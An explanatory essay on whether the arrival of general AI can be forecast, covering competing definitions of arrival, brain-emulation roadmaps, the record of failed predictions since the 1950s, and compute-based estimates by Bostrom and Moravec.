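# Can the arrival of general AI be forecast? Why progress in heuristic AI research is hard to predict

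## What heuristic AI is and what a forecast must define

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do work for which people need intelligence, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a delivery route. Since the field began in the 1950s, some researchers have aimed to build general AI, a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do. Nobody has a theory of what such a system must contain, so most researchers build something, test it, keep what works and try again. "Heuristic AI", which is not a standard technical term, here means AI built from methods that people find by trial and error, without a theory of what suffices for general intelligence and without copying a brain.

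A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps but isn't guaranteed to. In a typical chess position, a player has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks six moves ahead, three for each side, faces some 1.8 billion lines of play. Its programmer might make it drop any line in which one side gives up its queen without immediately winning something back. If that rule and a few others like it leave ten moves per position, the count falls to one million, and the program can use the time it saves to look further ahead. It will also miss the occasional brilliant queen sacrifice. The programmer judges whether the trade-off is worthwhile by playing the new version against the old one a few thousand times and counting the wins, not by proving a theorem.

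Today's leading systems contain few hand-written rules of that sort. Their developers train neural networks, which are very large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers. A computer adjusts those numbers slightly, example after example, to bring the formula's output closer to what the developers want. Mathematicians understand this adjustment process quite well. The heuristic part is choosing how many layers the network has, how they connect, which data go in and in what order, and how big each adjustment should be. Designers settle most of this by experiment and explain why it works later, if at all. In 2015, two Google researchers introduced batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals passing between layers. It spread fast because networks trained faster with it. Three years later, when developers were already using the method widely, another group published experiments suggesting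 that the inventors' explanation of the speed-up was wrong.

A trained network and a chess program with a pruning rule both come from heuristic research, despite their difference in scale. In both cases, the developers know that the system works before they know why. They can say a lot about last year's improvements, but they can't list the parts still missing, because only a theory of general intelligence would provide that list.

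### Brain emulation, where the steps have names

Heuristic AI contrasts with brain emulation, which involves scanning a brain in fine detail, building a model of it and running the model on a computer. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) placed approaches to general AI on a spectrum, with techniques that owe nothing to biology at one end and emulation at the other. He thought the approaches modelled on biology looked more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can take apart the one physical system they already know to be intelligent, though some "unnatural" method might succeed sooner.

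A year earlier, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote a technical roadmap for the emulation route, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They argued that emulation seems to have a well-defined goal, whereas AI lacked "any clear metric of how far we are from success". Having a goal let them divide the work into three capabilities (scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model) and split each into smaller tasks, such as tracing cells and identifying synapses, the junctions between neurons. Their milestones run from an animal with a small fixed nervous system, like the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*, through an insect or snail and a mouse to a human. Under this plan, the builders need to know the brain's parts, their connections and the local rules by which each part changes state, but understanding how the brain produces thought is mostly optional.

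Once forecasters have listed the parts a system needs, they can estimate when the hardware will be available. If an adequate model must track the electrical state of every small compartment of every neuron, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it needs 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, based on about 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, a thousand operations per compartment at each step, and ten thousand steps a second. They then extend price trends to find the earliest year in which a million dollars buys that much computing power, which is 2033 on the trend for supercomputers and 2068 on the trend for ordinary machines. If simpler model neurons suffice, the years become 2019 and 2042. If the model has to include the cell's metabolism, they become 2044 and 2087. These dates are for the hardware alone and span 68 years, but because the calculation is explicit, a critic can identify which number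 to dispute.

Progress on the list is also measurable. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They also identify a remaining gap, which is that no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in any species.

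Forecasters of brain emulation have a long list of tasks to work from, and forecasters of heuristic AI do not. This difference is easy to overstate, because brain emulation also has a few large open questions. The 2008 roadmap assumes that the brain's finer workings stop mattering below some level of detail, and it concedes that the project fails if no such level exists. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as a central open question, and add that the field lacks standard criteria for judging an emulation.

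Progress in a narrow skill can be easier to forecast if the skill can be measured, even when researchers achieve it by rules of thumb. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrongly predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. But chess has a rating scale that applies to both people and programs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the first edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. They needed a measure of chess skill, but not a theory of it. The paper reported that no such metric existed for machine intelligence in general. Test suites have multiplied since then, but a test score measures the distance to general AI only if someone has defined general AI.

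### What counts as arrival

Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it. Most definitions of general AI accordingly describe abilities rather than mechanisms, but a forecast must still specify which occupations the machine can do, how well, and at what cost. Muehlhauser's definition required a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that someone interested in jobs might prefer 70% of occupations at the same cost as a human worker, while someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a handful of occupations, including AI research and computer security, and require 90th-percentile skill at any cost. These definitions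 describe different events, which would presumably happen at different dates.

Many published dates refer to one of four targets. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), comes from surveys of AI researchers run by the group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the basic wording, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) adds some instructions to respondents. Two more come from questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and earn points for accuracy. The easier question, first posted as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, is now called "weakly general AI". The harder one concerns the "first general AI system", and the prediction site Manifold copies its criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The fourth target is artificial general intelligence (AGI) as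 defined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of specialists and of people with strong forecasting records.

| Target | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Whether anyone adopts them; tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury |
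| Weakly general AI | One system passes a modest Turing test (a judge takes it for a person in conversation), scores 90% on puzzles about ambiguous sentences, reaches the 75th percentile in the maths part of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learns to explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game within 100 hours of play | Jobs, cost, physical work |
| First general AI system | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound against judges who try to expose it; it also assembles a model car and does well on a broad question-and-answer test | Jobs, cost |
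| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Physical work; systems that a laboratory keeps to itself |

A machine that does all office work superbly but has no hands could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. It would fail HLMI, because "every task" includes surgery and truck driving, and it would fail the Metaculus question that requires building a model car. A machine that can do every task, including manual work, but costs six times a human wage would pass both Metaculus questions. It would fail HLMI and the Institute's definition only because of its price.

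Unlike the other definitions, weakly general AI is defined by proxies. All of them are easy for a typical college-educated person, and meeting them doesn't imply that a system could do a job. The requirement that the system be "unified" is meant to reduce this problem by ruling out a bundle of four separate programs. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress in the game. The criteria could also exclude a very capable model. The system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, a condition that a model trained on much of the internet could easily break.

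Definitions also differ over whose abilities set the standard. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted in the Manifold question *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, distinguishes "human-level" AI, which has the core abilities of one well-educated person, from "economy-level" AI, which has the specialised know-how of everybody together. HLMI and the Institute's AGI are economy-level targets, and no human would meet either. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a target somewhere between the two. It describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, so the standard depends heavily on how "most" is interpreted.

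Forecasts that use the same term can still define it differently. The questionnaire for Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2014 survey, which appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), also used the term HLMI, but defined it as a machine able to do most jobs no worse than a typical person does them. "Most" and "typical" set a far lower bar than "every" and "better and more cheaply". Any trend drawn from the two surveys would therefore partly reflect the change in definition. Muehlhauser suspected that the forecasts he collected might have been about "radically different things", and the two definitions of HLMI are a clear example of that problem.

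Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened. On Metaculus, a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle the question, and if there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists whether, and when, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so strictly speaking they were forecasting a vote.

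### How to read a date

Once the target is fixed, a forecast is a probability distribution rather than a single year. It assigns a probability to each year in which the event might happen, and some probability to its never happening. Here is an invented example from a forecaster at the end of 2026 who thinks that current methods might just be enough, that a giant computing project due in 2045 has an unusually good chance, and that otherwise the wait could be long.

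| Years | Chance in each year | Total chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 2% | 10% |
| 2032–2044 | 1% | 23% |
| 2045 | 5% | 28% |
| 2046–2067 | 1% | 50% |
| 2068–2127 | 0.5% | 80% |
| Later or never | | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2045. The forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2067, which is the median. A journalist could use the same table to report that this person sees a one-in-ten chance of general AI within five years, expects it in 2045, or puts it four decades off, and each report would have some basis. "Probably not within thirty years" would also be accurate, although the forecaster gives arrival by then a 39% chance. The forecast has no average date, because "never" has no year to average. This is one good reason forecasters prefer medians.

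A published median may be conditional, and it can be calculated in more than one way. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives 2050, assuming that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or roughly 40%. A group's median is sometimes the middle forecaster's answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* instead fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, combined the curves and reported the year at which the combined curve reaches 50%. The two methods can give different years from the same answers.

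A forecaster's probabilities deserve trust if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. If a weather service announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about thirty of them, the service is well calibrated at that level. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. A service that gave the average chance of rain for the year every day could be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

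The check also needs many forecasts, and general AI will arrive at most once. Its arrival in 2031 wouldn't prove the forecaster in the table wrong, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Nor would its absence after 2067, because the forecaster gave that even odds. Only a record on other questions that resolve sooner could show whether events this person gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

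## The view that the arrival date cannot be known

Some people who have thought about general AI for years conclude that nobody can say when it will arrive. They think it depends on ideas nobody has had yet, so even a careful forecaster who names a decade is guessing.

### Ideas nobody has had yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general version of this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the course of history depends heavily on what people come to know, and that nobody can know today what they will only find out tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the wheel. To explain the prediction, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, which amounts to inventing the wheel.

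Popper's argument rules out foreseeing what a discovery will contain, but not when someone will make it, because people can often state a problem long before they can solve it. Mathematicians often state such problems, but they are not very good at predicting when they will be solved. Muehlhauser, writing in 2013 for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI), repeated a story that David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of his day, made three such predictions to an audience in the early 1920s. He said that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The order turned out to be the reverse. The transcendence proof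 came a few years later, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, pointed out that a forecaster of general AI may not know which insights are missing. They distinguished between grind, progress that comes from money and hard work, and insight, which requires a new and unexpected idea. People forecast grind fairly well. Video game studios often announce release dates that are too early, but rarely absurdly so, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has been predictable because the efforts of many engineers average out. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that a forecast based on grind is credible only if its author can show that grind is enough. They thought the brain emulation roadmap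 was one of the few that did.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that it needed new insights. In 1977, he told a reporter that the field required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he expected the work to take five to 500 years. Such a wide range is reasonable from someone who can't list the missing insights. Even if a researcher found one, McCarthy still wouldn't have known how many remained.

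### The view from close up

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even the people doing the research often don't notice when they are nearly finished. In 1901, he wrote, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he supervised the first one.

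Both stories are roughly right. The first is Wilbur Wright's own recollection, from a 1908 speech, of his mood after a summer of disappointing glider tests. That autumn, the brothers built a wind tunnel and found that the published figures had led them to expect too much lift. By the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control. His estimate was badly wrong, but he would probably have given a much shorter one a year later.

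The figure for Fermi comes from another physicist, Leo Szilard. Szilard recalled that early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said ten per cent. "90% confident that it was impossible" is a rather unfair description of that forecast, since Fermi gave the event a 10% chance. The reactor first ran in December 1942, so the gap was also closer to four years than three.

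Szilard did foresee the neutron chain reaction, nine years before one was achieved. He thought of it in September 1933, the day after Ernest Rutherford, then the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine". But a newspaper reader in 1933 would have had no good reason to believe Szilard over Rutherford. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a few people may be able to predict the timing of a breakthrough, but nobody else knows to listen to them.

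A few famous cases can't show how often experts are surprised, because nobody collects the occasions on which a scientist said "fifty years" and it took fifty. Yudkowsky accepts this, and makes the more careful claim that "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", which a researcher can think two years before success as easily as fifty. Outsiders are even worse placed to predict the date, because it depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most people judge by what they know themselves. They also judge by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a result in neural networks has to be before one computer science graduate can reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. Someone who infers that general AI must be far off because today's work is painfully difficult is ignoring the tools that researchers will have in five years.

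He also describes a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that general AI was very distant. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot wouldn't put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that programs, which then scored 50% to 60% on Winograd schemas (the puzzles about ambiguous sentences that Metaculus uses), wouldn't reach 80% or 90%. Within months, a program had reached about 70%. Programs reached roughly 90% in 2019, so the second panelist seems to have been narrowly right. Yudkowsky's complaint was that people who hesitate to predict two years ahead shouldn't sound so sure about ten. The complaint is fair, although the two tasks aren't quite the same, since a doctor may know roughly how long people live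 without being able to say which patients will fall ill this month.

The essay's title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room and then let in smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look frightened, and that a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no equivalent for general AI, because every impressive result can be explained in two ways. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned that AI had advanced, but also that a program could play superb chess without being generally intelligent.

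Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, doubts that fire alarms work like this even for fires. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In her view, groups usually escape danger because evidence builds up, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and agreeing with them gradually becomes easier. Her reply is mostly about how society reacts to a risk, but it also bears on forecasting, because Yudkowsky expects researchers to stay about as uncertain as they are now until general AI is very near. If the evidence does build up, forecasts should improve as the date approaches, even if nobody can name the year.

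### Forecasting without feedback

Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological studies of expertise. Experts tend to judge well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts and analyse them objectively, and above all when they soon learn how each judgement turned out. Weather forecasters, for example, make a prediction every day and find out the next day whether they were right. Experts tend to judge badly when the task is unique, when they disagree about what they are looking at, and when feedback comes late or never.

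General AI is close to the worst case for expert forecasting, since many of the people who predict its date will be retired or dead before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala found only one clearly favourable condition, which is that everybody expects errors. Expertise in neural networks doesn't help much, because researchers get daily feedback on whether a network works but none on their predictions of when general AI will arrive.

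Forecasters can partly make up for this by splitting the problem into parts and publishing predictions about the intermediate steps. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprisingly large number instead reported only a feeling. One of their two examples was Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. When he published the data five years later, in *AI timeline prediction data*, he acknowledged that he no longer stood by that date.

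### What people predicted from 1957 to 1973

AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, as Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. People still quote the earliest predictions, which have had the most time to be proved wrong, as a warning. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals and found that only some deserve their bad reputation.

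In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", without giving a date. He gave ten years for computer music that critics would take seriously and for a computer chess champion, which he and Newell predicted again in 1958. In 1960, Simon added that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks that people read too much into this sentence, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This is only a partial defence, because people have a comparative advantage in jobs they do relatively cheaply, even if machines are able to do every job. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was clear, and it had not come true by 1980.

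I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, gave specific dates. In 1959, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between 1972 and 1989, provided that it came within a century. In 1962, he estimated that it would arrive in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970, his date for an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was "1994 ± 10", sixteen years later than his 1962 estimate.

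Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". He was wrong on any ordinary meaning of "generation". A more notorious prediction may not be his. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, was certainly unreliable. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that a robot was ready to explore the moon for months when, according to one historian, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had really shared McCarthy's view, which he remembered as "four to four hundred years". But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates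 from 1981, so nobody can be sure what he thought in 1970.

Less famous researchers were more cautious. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. He published the results the following year.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 |
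| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The most common answer, "more than 50 years", was correct, but it has no upper limit. Michie also didn't ask respondents how confident they were. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, which counts 63 respondents rather than 67, he seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so a respondent who expected 35 would have had to round up or down.

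Even so, the survey is evidence against the usual story that the whole field, in its early years, expected thinking machines by 1980. Some of the field's most prominent members did, and they were the ones who gave talks and interviews. By Muehlhauser's account, few experts discussed general AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because they had watched these predictions fail. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. He knows of no further expert survey on the question until 2005.

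### Ninety-five predictions

To study the record as a whole, Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature for MIRI. Of these, 95 said when AI would arrive, and Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year itself if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median answer if the forecast came from a group of experts. This required some judgement, since "within thirty years" might mean a range or a deadline.

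The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Still, many predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that the paper attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 that it attributed to non-experts. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will remember to check. But the evidence that forecasters are especially drawn to that range is weaker than it looks, because someone who picks a range after looking at scattered data can usually find a cluster. In his blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong set out to test a stereotype of 20 to 30 years, found that it didn't quite fit, and then noticed that 15 to 25 would.

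Armstrong and Sotala also tested a second cynical explanation, the Maes-Garreau law. It goes back to a 1993 talk by the computer scientist Pattie Maes about colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She had plotted the dates they predicted for this against the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched. She didn't keep the data. Kevin Kelly, who named the law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), collected predictions of the "singularity", the moment at which superhuman AI transforms everything, and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming the forecaster lived to 100.

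That allowance is generous, because a 40-year-old who says "in twenty years" passes the test without any wishful thinking. Armstrong and Sotala tried a stricter version on 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports another check on an edited version of the data. If people expected AI just in time to save them, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. The law may still hold for the mind-copying that Maes asked about. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that copying could save a person from death fairly directly, whereas human-level AI by itself wouldn't, so the wish to survive is less likely to distort predictions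 of when AI will arrive.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, resulted from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which apparently meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained intuition. Armstrong and Sotala had treated that entry as marking the experts. They therefore counted Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did, and they counted Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and remarked that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

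Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The table separates people who work on building general AI (AGI researchers) from other AI researchers.

| Group | Put AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts counted only 13 by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers. The median date was 2033 for the AGI researchers and 2051 for the others. This difference doesn't show that either group knows more, because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose a career in building it, and that career gives them a reason to expect it soon.

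A third finding had seemed especially damning. By 2012, 15 of the predicted dates had passed without general AI, and these failed forecasts had predicted similar waits for AI to those in the full set. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasters were probably repeating the old mistakes. AI Impacts objected that predictions of short waits fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2012, six of these nine equal groups of predictions would have failed. Ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. So if forecasters' habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have had shorter waits than the full set. They didn't, which suggests that habits had changed.

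AI Impacts also compared earlier and later predictions directly. Those made before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for general AI, which gives some support to Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion. But all six predictions made before 1980 had waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is 1.6%, the same as getting six heads in a row, so the pioneers probably were unusually optimistic.

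The collection is also a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70% of a later version of it came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People are also more likely to announce a date if it is early. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the dates in the surveys were about a decade later.

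### What a failed date shows

People have been predicting general AI wrongly since the 1950s. These failures are evidence about the forecasters, and don't mean that general AI must be a long way off. Good's missed date of 1978 shows that he couldn't predict general AI sixteen years ahead, but by itself it doesn't show whether the right date was 2030 or 2300.

The record is also bound to look too optimistic, whether or not it is, because until general AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be proved wrong. Someone who predicted it for 2150 may be just as wrong as Good, but nobody can tell yet. In computer chess, the predicted event has happened, so both kinds of mistake are visible. In 1989, the chess programmer David Levy asked 43 participants in the world computer championship when a program would beat the human champion. According to MIRI, one gave the correct year, 1997.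 Thirteen said 1992 to 1995, twenty-eight said 1998 or later, and one said never. These people knew the problem better than almost anyone, and more than twice as many were too pessimistic as too optimistic.

If the arrival date can't be known, nobody can know that it is distant. In the same 2013 article, Muehlhauser thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, and equally unreasonable to be 70% confident that it would take more than 100. Anyone who accepts both limits must give at least a 30% chance to arrival after 2043 and at least a 30% chance to arrival before 2113. Bostrom took a similar position in his 2009 essay, where he spread his credence over arrival times of a couple of decades, many decades and centuries. Both men were still forecasting, and even distributions as wide as theirs rule out many views, including the confident view that AI needs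 no thought for the next fifty years.

A comment on Yudkowsky's essay shows how a date can be unpredictable even when the odds are known. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, no matter how many have already failed. A player who keeps saying "about twenty more" is therefore right every time. For the same reason, researchers in a field that always seems to be twenty years from its goal aren't necessarily fooling themselves. AI Impacts makes this point about its own data, where the typical wait hardly changed between one generation of forecasters and the next. But the dice player can count the sides, while a forecaster of general AI has to guess how many there are and has reason to raise that guess a little after each failed roll.

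The most serious challenge to this view is that progress can be regular even when discoveries aren't. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey paper by Katja Grace and colleagues, makes this argument. It agrees that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but points out that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar power has been remarkably steady, and that AI performance in areas such as game-playing and computer vision had also shown steady trends.

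Suppose general AI needs four great insights, which come at random but on average once a decade. The expected wait is 40 years, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20 years, so a wait of 20 or 60 years would be unremarkable. Now suppose it needs 4,000 small improvements, which also come at random, but on average 100 times a year. The expected wait is again 40 years, but the standard deviation is only about eight months, because the short and long delays mostly cancel out. The total wait is therefore much easier to predict, even though each improvement still comes at random.

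McCarthy's Einsteins belong to the first picture and Moore's law to the second. Much of the disagreement about forecasting general AI is about which picture fits heuristic research. Developers make many small experimental gains every year, which suggests the second, but occasionally a new design changes the whole field, which suggests the first. Even in the second picture, a forecaster has to know whether the total is 4,000 or 40,000. A steady trend shows how fast the field is moving along some scale, but getting a date from it also requires knowing which point on the scale corresponds to general AI. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that he knew of no measure on which anyone had convincingly identified that point. The point forecasters had tried most often was the computing power of the human brain, which Bostrom, among others, had estimated in 1998.

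## The view that computing power sets the date

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so forecasters can use it to guess how much computing power general AI needs. If they know roughly how much computing a brain does, and computers improve at a steady rate, they can work out when computers will match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

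People who hold this view blame the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s on slow computers. For decades, AI researchers worked on machines that carried out about a million instructions a second. Computing was getting cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. Moravec thought a million instructions a second was about what an insect's brain could do. If he was right, Simon and Minsky were trying to produce human intelligence on hardware about as powerful as an insect's brain, and their failure is weak evidence about what better hardware would allow.

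### Two ways to count a brain's operations

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying four numbers. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each neuron has about 5,000 synapses, each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains about 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup>. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together so that noise doesn't drown the signal, and a program could probably imitate a whole group at once.

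Moravec started his estimate of the brain's computing power with the retina, which engineers could already imitate. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. In an earlier version, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got a tenth of that.

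The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand even after Bostrom's rounding. But a thousand is only ten doublings, and Bostrom expected computer speeds to double every 12 to 18 months. The fastest machine in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second.

| Requirement | Doublings needed after 1997 | Bostrom's date, doubling every 12 months | Bostrom's date, doubling every 18 months |
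|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> (Moravec) | 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> (Bostrom, before rounding) | 17 | 2015 | 2024 |

These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers could use one like it.

### The hardware came on time

In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, within his first window. The American machine Summit led TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) ranking of supercomputers with 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>. According to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018), it was the first to pass Bostrom's rounded figure. Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded one in 2020. In the November 2026 ranking, TOP500 (2026) places the Chinese machine LineShine first at 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, about 22,000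 times Moravec's estimate for a brain.

That is a very good result for a forecast of up to 26 years. Between 1997 and 2018, the record doubled about every 15 months, in the middle of Bostrom's range, although the doubling time has since lengthened to about 23 months. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. A $1,600 graphics card that went on sale in 2022 performs about 80 trillion operations a second, so he was nearly right about speed. He was much further off on memory. He estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million megabytes, one byte for each synapse, and the card has about 24,000.

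Bostrom's forecast for software was less accurate. He expected researchers to copy the brain's basic principles, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough for this by 2012, but they still don't. In a 2008 postscript, he reported no major breakthrough in general AI and gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033.

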